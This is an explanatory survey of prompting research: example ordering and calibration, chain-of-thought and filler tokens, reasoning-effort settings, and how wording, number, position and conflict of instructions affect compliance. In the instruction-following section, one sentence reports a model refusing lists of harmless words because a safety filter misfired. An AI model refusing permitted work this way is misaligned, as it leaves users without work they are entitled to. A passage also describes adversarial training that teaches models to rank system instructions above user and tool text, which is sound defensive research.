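In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, close to a model trained on the full dataset, while others gave around 50%, no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues found the same with a small version of GPT-3, whose accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order. In one prompt with two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

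Larger models were less sensitive to the order of the examples on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding examples improved accuracy but did not remove the differences between orders, and an order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders that work well in general are still hard to find.

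Most of the bad orders had the same symptom, which was that the model gave far too many reviews the same label. Zhao and colleagues trace this to three biases:

- Majority label bias favours labels that are common in the prompt. It can make one example worse than none, because the model often just repeats that example's label.
- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, the small GPT-3 called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
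- Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. When sorting descriptions into 14 balanced categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Common token bias resembles the preference for likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in their cipher experiments. The other two biases come from the prompt, so they change whenever someone adds, removes or moves an example.

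### Correcting the bias

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and then divides it out. The developer keeps the examples but replaces the new review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. Call the probabilities that the model actually gives p₀, and its probabilities for a real review p. The corrected probabilities are

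q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here, multiplying by diag(p₀)⁻¹ divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A". Softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing which is largest, so the division is enough to pick a label.

With the two examples about acting and a beautiful film, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it rates a lukewarm review as 58% positive and 42% negative. Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". With calibration, the scores are

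Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94
Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10

and the answer becomes "Negative". The review made the model less inclined to say "Positive" than an empty input did. In effect, the threshold for a positive answer has moved from 50% to 61.8%.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three meaningless inputs. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. A few scores fell slightly. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it assumes that all labels should start out equally likely, which may not suit a task where one label is much more common.

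Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy a lot but still left large differences between orders. To choose an order, they had the model generate some unlabelled test inputs, tried each order on them, and preferred the orders that produced the most even spread of labels. This improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across 11 tasks.

### How much more examples add

A simple mathematical model shows why additional examples tend to bring less and less. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, consider a task defined by d unknown numbers, where each example gives one noisy clue about them. If nothing else is known, the best possible predictor has an expected squared error, after t examples, of

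d / (t − d − 1), for t greater than d + 1

With five unknown numbers, the error is 1.25 after 10 examples, 0.36 after 20 and 0.05 after 100.

The same model also gives the number of examples that a description can replace. If a description narrows each unknown number down to a variance of 1/c, the error is d/c. Setting the two errors equal gives t = c + d + 1, so with c = 100 and d = 5, a description can replace 106 examples. However, if there is a one in ten chance that the description belongs to a different task, it replaces fewer than five on its own. Adding examples restores much of its value, because they show whether the description applies. Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models on such problems. Without reasoning, every model underused very precise descriptions, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason first.

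Measurements on real tasks also show gains levelling off. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested up to 32 on a harder problem in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Their models read a list of fruits from a random walk around a hidden grid, with a fruit on each square, and had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, clearly helped, but each additional example helped less.

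The researchers also looked for the grid in the models' internal vectors and recovered it equally well with and without solved cases in the prompt. But erasing it harmed the answers more when the prompt included solved cases. The cases apparently helped the models use a representation of the grid that they already had.

### When examples help and when they hurt

For models that answer directly, how much examples help depends heavily on the task. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 12 open models on Ukrainian texts, with reasoning switched off in the Qwen3 models, and got valid scores for ten. Examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on sorting news by topic, but only 3.4 points on predicting the outcome of court cases. The court examples may have been less useful because Ovcharov cut them to 300 characters to fit the smaller models. Scores fell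 in three of the 20 comparisons, by 2.5 points at most, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

Reasoning models can lose much more accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed five such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, how DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had solved problems similar to the one in the question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, adding one worked solution reduced accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and adding three reduced it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA Diamond were smaller.

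The models often copied too much from a problem that only looked the same. In one case, the worked solution was for a problem that banned adjacent pairs. In the new problem, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, which allows pairs but forbids three in a row. The model treated this as a ban on pairs. Accuracy improved when the model first compared the two problems and noted which methods might carry over, then solved the new one without the worked solution in view. This procedure raised the AIME accuracy of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, from 34% to 48%.

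Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without examples and that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its own. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), however, argues that examples do improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking. The difficulty of the problem may also matter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, found that longer worked examples generally helped base models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On harder problems, examples could limit how long the models reasoned, so the developers left the examples out.

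### What can be deleted from an example

If examples work mainly by showing the kind of task and the form of the answer, much of their text should be unnecessary. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested this in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by deleting as much as they could. The task was to break requests for Python code into numbered requirements and join these in a logical formula. The prompt contained one solved example of 1,749 characters. A program removed a piece of it, checked whether the model still gave the same answers to two test cases, and restored the piece if the answers changed. It then repeated this with smaller pieces until it could delete nothing more.

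The program deleted an average of 65.3% of the characters across six open models, each run at two levels of randomness. The share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, which needed only about 29 tokens of the example. Larger models generally needed less, but the model family also mattered.

Notes explaining how one request related to the previous one were the easiest to remove, losing 72.6% of their characters. Labels numbering the requests, such as "P1", lost 42.6%, and the text of the requirements lost 45.5%. The models therefore relied more on the example's structure than on its explanations, much as Min and colleagues' models relied on the format and the set of labels.

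These percentages may not hold for other prompts, since they come from one example and two test cases. Some of the shortened prompts were less reliable. When the researchers ran each one ten more times, only four of the six models matched the original answers every time at the lowest randomness setting, and only three did at the higher setting. The most heavily shortened prompts also tended to work poorly on other models.

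## Asking the model to write out its steps

A solved example can include the working as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added working to few-shot prompts and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11. Their version also shows that two cans of three make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the prompt with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

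Eight examples with written-out steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Scores on one-step problems improved little or not at all. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with examples without steps.

### "Let's think step by step"

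A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without any examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. They then gave the model a second prompt containing the question, its working and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that it would finish with a number.

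With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts containing eight examples with answers but no working reached only 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight examples with working gave the best results, 93.0% and 48.7%.

The researchers also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. These are most of the results:

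| Phrase at the start of the answer | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7% |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3% |
| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8% |
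| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1% |
| No phrase | | 17.7% |

The phrase "First," doesn't ask the model to reason, yet it did almost as well as the best phrase, probably because a list of steps naturally follows it. The low score for the phrase about reaching an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, since a model that followed it would also score badly.

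Most of the reported gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, came from how the researchers extracted the answer rather than from reasoning. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the phrase. But when the prompts asked for the final answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K remained under the same check.

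### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. That token is then added to the input, so the next pass can build on it.

The expression ((7 × 3 − 5) × 4 + 8) / 6 has five operations, and each after the first needs the result of the one before. A small model that could do only two dependent operations in one pass would get as far as 16 if it had to answer at once, and would have to guess the rest. If it could write "16" first, the next pass would start from that number and reach 16 × 4 + 8 = 72. After it wrote "72", a third pass would do the division and get 12. The same reasoning applies to larger networks. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately does at most 100 layers of work in sequence, but if it writes 50 tokens of working first, the longest possible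 sequence is 5,100 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input. Without these steps, a transformer can solve only highly parallel problems, the kind that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. For an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates its state each time. Such a machine can track five objects through a long series of swaps, for example. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

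These results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and the claim that steps add power relies on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Because they concern inputs of growing length, they don't rule out a correct answer to a short sum in one pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answer arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, and it got about 46% right.

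### Extra computation or a familiar kind of text?

A simpler explanation is that the phrase makes the model produce text resembling a worked solution. Many textbooks and forum posts contain such solutions, and "Let's think step by step" would be a natural opening for one. This explains why "First," worked and "Abrakadabra!" did not, and how the phrase could have such an effect on models that nobody had trained to respond to it.

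The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns why the model starts writing steps and the other why the steps then help. But the style of a worked solution is not enough by itself. Wei and colleagues tested this by placing the working after the answer in their examples, and accuracy was about the same as with no working at all. The model had already written the answer, so the reasoning that followed could not improve it.

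They also tested extra tokens without reasoning. The model had to write a row of meaningless dots, called filler tokens, before its answer, one for each character of the equation that would solve the problem. This did not help either. The result does not necessarily count against the computing explanation, because dots add a different kind of computation from written steps. Each dot gives the network another position at which to work, but because every dot is the same, the model cannot use it to send an intermediate result back to the first layer. Dots therefore allow more work in parallel but not a longer sequence of steps.

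Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that parallel work can be enough for some problems. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task called 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7). At each dot, the network can add one pair of items, and a later layer can check whether a third item completes any of the pairs. With dots, the models reached 100% accuracy. Without dots, they failed on longer lists, even after five times as much training.

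The models learned to use the dots only after training on written solutions that divided the work into independent pieces. They did not learn when later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots, and earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain.

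Some newer models gain from filler without special training. Greenblatt gave models fairly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing, and on arithmetic problems filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%. Written reasoning helped Opus 4.5 far more than filler did. When it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems.

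Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two open models to see how the computation differs. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. They then traced where each intermediate value appeared in the network. With no filler, the values appeared one after another from the lower layers to the higher ones. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but across more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler resembled a single pass spread over more positions, as the theory would suggest, while written steps gave the model intermediate results to continue from.

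The theory also suggests that written steps should help most when each operation in a problem depends on earlier ones. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an analysis of over 100 papers with new tests on 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam of factual and academic questions, writing out steps made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

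### Models that reason without being asked

The phrase became less important once developers trained models to write steps by default. OpenAI's o1 made this approach popular in 2024, and DeepSeek described its own method about four months later, when it released DeepSeek-R1. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, DeepSeek used problems in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its working in the right format, but the quality of the working did not affect the reward. Models trained this way still learned to write longer reasoning, go back over it and correct their own mistakes.

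In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much "Think step by step" still helped by comparing it with an instruction to answer directly without explaining or thinking. They ran each prompt 25 times on every GPQA Diamond question, as in the Wharton tests of roles and tips.

Among the five non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained most on average, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4% was not statistically significant. Answers took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models gained much less for the extra time. o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Their answers took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds.

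Writing out steps could also make a model less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on average, but the share of questions it answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%. A small error rate is enough to cause this. If the trials are independent, a model that gets a question right 99% of the time will answer it correctly in all 25 trials about 78% of the time. At 98%, that falls to about 60%.

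The older models' gains are partly due to the baseline, a direct prompt that told them not to reason. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction either way, many of the models still wrote out some steps. For these models, avoiding a demand for an immediate answer was more useful advice than asking for steps.

### From a phrase to a setting

Developers now mostly control reasoning with an effort setting. In many models this is still text in the prompt, but text that training has given a specific meaning. Raschka describes Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, whose system prompt contains a line such as "Thinking effort level: 0.8". During training, the company varied this number and charged the model a cost for each token it wrote. The exact formula is not public, but Raschka infers that the reward was roughly

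reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the effort level and λ(e), the cost per token, is lower when e is higher. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, and 1,000 more tokens of working raise the chance of getting it from 80% to 85%. The extra working is then worth 0.05 on average. If low effort charges 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, training discourages it. If high effort charges 0.01, training encourages it.

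DeepSeek V4's highest reasoning setting adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." The wording resembles a prompting trick from 2022, but DeepSeek trained the model separately for this mode, with more room for reasoning and a smaller penalty for length. Raschka points out that the same words would not have the same effect on another model.

More reasoning effort often improves results, particularly on hard problems. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems as 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. On MMLU, its accuracy rose only from 85.9% at low effort to 90.0% at high. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss model's score rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at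 high effort on the third of questions people found hardest, but it showed no such gain on the easiest third.

Higher reasoning-effort settings do not always help. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tested agents on large business data tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score rose with each increase in effort, from 33.3 at low to 51.8 at extra-high, but Qwen 3.8 Max's score fell from 26.3 at medium to 24.4 at high. Qwen has a shorter context window than the other models and was the only one to run out of space, which longer reasoning makes more likely.

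In some current models, a phrase in the prompt can do little to turn reasoning off. OpenAI lists effort levels from "none" to "max", but its GPT-6.2 models don't accept "none". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. The second phrase does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes tests in which telling the model to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. At high effort, the default for developers, the model thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort when easy requests take too long. The setting barely changes the length of replies, so a developer who wants shorter ones still has to ask for them in the prompt.

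## How the wording, number and position of instructions affect compliance

Developers can control a model's reasoning with a line of text because they have trained the model to respond to that line. Ordinary requests work in much the same way, because instruction tuning trains models to carry out requests. But this training is imperfect, so a model may follow an instruction in one wording and not in another. It may also fail to follow the instruction when the prompt contains many others or the conversation runs long.

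### How training makes a request an instruction

Instruction tuning usually has two stages. In the first, the model still learns to predict the next token, but only from examples in which someone asks for something and the reply provides it. In the second, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that people rated highly.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) traces the first stage to FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained on more than 60 tasks, each described in ordinary language. FLAN then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not been trained on, without any solved examples in the prompt. InstructGPT added the second stage. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

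A chat model often receives instructions from several sources, and these can conflict. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the company trains its models to rank them in this order, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, tool. System messages can hold safety policies, while developer messages hold instructions for a particular product. (Many researchers use "system prompt" for both.) Tool messages contain tool output, such as the text of a web page. In OpenAI's example, the developer tells the model to tutor a student in maths without giving away answers, and the student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A model that follows the ranking helps the student factor the equation instead of replying "x = −1".

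OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow the higher-ranking message when two messages conflict (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). In the artificial conflicts used for training, a higher-ranking message might restrict the model to answering "Yes" or "No", while a lower-ranking one is written to elicit a different answer. A short program checks the reply against the higher-ranking instruction, and the model earns a reward if it complied. The instructions are kept simple because failure on a complicated one could mean either that the model ranked the messages wrongly or that it couldn't do the task. The researchers also chose tasks on which refusing everything would not earn a high reward, and generated new adversarial examples during training.

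After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user messages, and from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user messages. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. However, its win rate against o1 in chat comparisons fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

### The same word count in different wordings

Compliance with length instructions is easy to test because software can check a response's length without anyone judging its quality. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such instructions to isolate the effect of wording. Their WISE test suite contains 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. For every model, they kept the request, target and settings the same and changed only the sentence that stated the target. They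 collected three responses for each combination from 13 models.

A program splits the whole visible response at spaces and line breaks and counts the pieces. A hyphenated word counts as one, and any heading or introductory phrase adds to the total. The response passes only if the count matches the target exactly. Two Gemini models produced very short responses whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the software extracted their text, so the main results cover the other eleven:

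| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The plain instruction failed half the time, and the "avoid" wording lowered compliance by another 20.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 29.0). Its misses were also larger, averaging about three words compared with 0.7 for the plain instruction. In one matched pair with a target of five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." after the plain instruction, but added "here" to the end after the "avoid" wording, making six. Haiku's compliance fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed,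 from 82.3% to 79.0%.

### Why negation does not explain the gap

The table only partly supports the advice, common in prompting guides, to say what you want rather than what you don't want, since the double negative "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested two other positive wordings on nine of the models. The plain instruction scored 54.9%. The longer "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the target at the end, scored 36.7%, only 2.9 points above the "avoid" wording.

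A sentence can therefore lose most of that compliance even if it contains no negation. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.8, which complied 83.0% of the time with the "avoid" wording but only 35.7% with the positive sentence that ended in the number.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a combination of length, the position of the target, sentence structure and negation. Their scores also follow a simpler pattern, in which every version with the phrase "exactly N words" scored above 46% and every version without it scored below 41%. The versions without it include four other wordings with "avoid" or an exclusion, the worst of which, "Use no word count except N", scored 18.7%. If the phrase is common in instruction-tuning data, this would resemble GPT-4 performing better on common ciphers than on rare ones. But the versions also differ in other ways, and the study was not designed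 to test this explanation.

The effect of "avoid" also depends on the requirement. When models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with "avoid". In most of these failures, the models left the keyword out, as if told to avoid the word itself. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the drop was smaller, from 89.4% to 80.6%. When asked for strictly valid JSON, a data format, models complied most often with the "avoid" wording, but only 20.6% of the time.

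To test whether the odd wordings were ambiguous to people, the researchers asked five people whether each of six wordings required exactly N words, for all four targets. At least 90% of the judgements for every wording were yes. The plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" each received 20 yes judgements out of 20, yet the models complied 12.2 points less often with the second, so ambiguity cannot account for that gap. The five people did not write any answers, so the study does not show how often people would hit the target, or whether awkward wording would make them miscount.

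The results also come mostly from models that answered without a chance to check their work. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off, and the researchers capped outputs at 120 tokens. A model that can draft a sentence, count the words and revise it may be less sensitive to the wording.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Prompts for real products can contain dozens of requirements. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500. According to Kutomanov, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly as the number of words grew, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

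Newer models do better on this test. Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, repeated it in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models included all 500 words. With longer lists, GPT-5.5 dipped once but still included about 99% of the words at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

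At these lengths, there were also failures other than omissions. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the full report would not fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its entire output on reasoning and write little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of harmless words.

Including a word is an easy requirement because the word can go almost anywhere and nothing written later undoes it. Requirements that depend on the entire text, such as an exact number of sentences, are harder to meet, even when given one at a time. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time.

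Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, mixed 36 kinds of requirement and gave 15 models between one and twelve of them together. One prompt, for example, asked for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in three paragraphs, with only short words and with three given words included. (Those requirements actually conflict if one of the given words contains an "e", so a prompt like this needs careful checking.)

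 Vasileva's software rejected incompatible combinations in advance, and in this case the words were "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

The average success rate on each requirement fell gradually, and this formula describes it closely:

success rate with k requirements ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

The chance of meeting all the requirements fell much faster. With eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The best model, GPT-5.5, dropped below a 50% chance of meeting them all at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

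Multiplication explains most of this. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of one another, so if a model meets each requirement with probability p, it meets all k with a probability of roughly pᵏ. At p = 0.9, the chance of meeting seven together is 48%, close to GPT-5.5's result. (The formula does not work on averages across models. A model at 70% and another at 10% average 40%, but nearly all the perfect responses come from the first.)

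The same arithmetic reconciles Vasileva's results with Arize's. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words looks almost perfect, but it still breaks 50 instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with between 10 and 160 rules on length, required words, opening text and other matters. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow them all in fewer than 2% of responses. To follow them all half the time, it would need to follow each one more than 99% of the time.

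Adding requirements also reduces compliance with some types more than others. In Vasileva's test, requirements about structure lost twice as much of their original success rate per added requirement as those about words. Asking the model to plan first did not help. Letting it correct its response, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of requirements it could handle by only one or two. Developers usually get better results by cutting requirements or having ordinary software enforce the ones it can check.

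The number of items to process has a similar effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models many items at once, such as film reviews to classify. Performance declined slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more.

### When instructions conflict

Longer lists of instructions are also more likely to contain some that are in tension with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, identify this tension as an important reason why compliance falls as the number of instructions grows. It cannot be the only reason, since Vasileva found a steep decline after removing incompatible combinations.

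In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 harmless pairs of contradictory instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the opposite one in the user's message, then swapped them. When given only one of the instructions, each model followed it at least 94% of the time. When given both, the models followed the one in the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

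A model might favour an instruction for reasons unrelated to its rank, such as its place in the prompt. To control for this, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Moving one of them from there to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, follow it 29 points less often.

When instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B's internal vector for the last token of the prompt contained information about which one the model would follow. A simple classifier could predict this from the vector with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and its wording alone. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable vector inside the network raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

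Newer and larger models generally do better when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, on average. Some conflicts were indirect, as when a system prompt banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". When a tool's output contradicted the user's instructions, models followed the user 69.6% of the time.

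Telling a model in the prompt which instructions take priority is a weak substitute for training it to follow that order. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which stating the order helped little and claims of social authority swayed models more than the intended order did. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends stating explicitly that the user's instructions take precedence over those in skill files, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file can make the model pause and stop before finishing the task.

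### Position and length

An instruction's position in a list can matter, but not consistently. Kutomanov reports that GPT-4 was better at including required words from early in a list, while Llama 3 8B was better with late ones. On IFScale, models missed later instructions noticeably more often when given 150 to 200 instructions, but at the highest numbers the errors were spread evenly across the list. Vasileva found that order made almost no difference with up to twelve requirements. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

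Position has a clearer effect on finding information in long prompts. According to Kutomanov's summary of *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known demonstration, models answered questions about a set of documents most accurately when the relevant one came at the beginning or end, and noticeably less accurately when it was in the middle. Later tests found that long prompts reduced accuracy even in models with large context windows. In NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no distinctive words with the passage that answers it, 11 of 13 models were less than half as accurate at 32,000 tokens as they were on short prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99.3% to 69.7%.

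Current models cope with much longer prompts than models did in 2023, but their recall can still become unreliable before a prompt fills the context window that the developer advertises. Eliav generated a fictional encyclopedia with 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training, and asked about facts in excerpts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed almost perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply, by an amount that also depended on the format of the text. In 5,760 questions about facts that the text did not contain, no model made up an answer. Near their limits, models instead refused to answer in as many as 79% to 90% of cases.

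Repeating important instructions at the end of the prompt is a simple way to improve compliance. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing another task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for rules that applied to the end of the response, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

### Instructions over many turns

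People often add details as a conversation goes on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, simulates this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving them to models over several turns. For a maths word problem, the first turn might ask how long something will take, and each later turn adds one fact or condition. The models did worse than when they received the same information all at once. One likely reason is that a model's early replies become part of the prompt, so an answer based on a wrong guess can influence later ones.

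Compliance can also fade over a conversation even when the instruction never changes. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took requirements from real conversations, such as not using pronouns, and tested how well 11 models followed them over 50 turns. With one requirement given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% with three requirements given at the start, and by 63% with three added one at a time.

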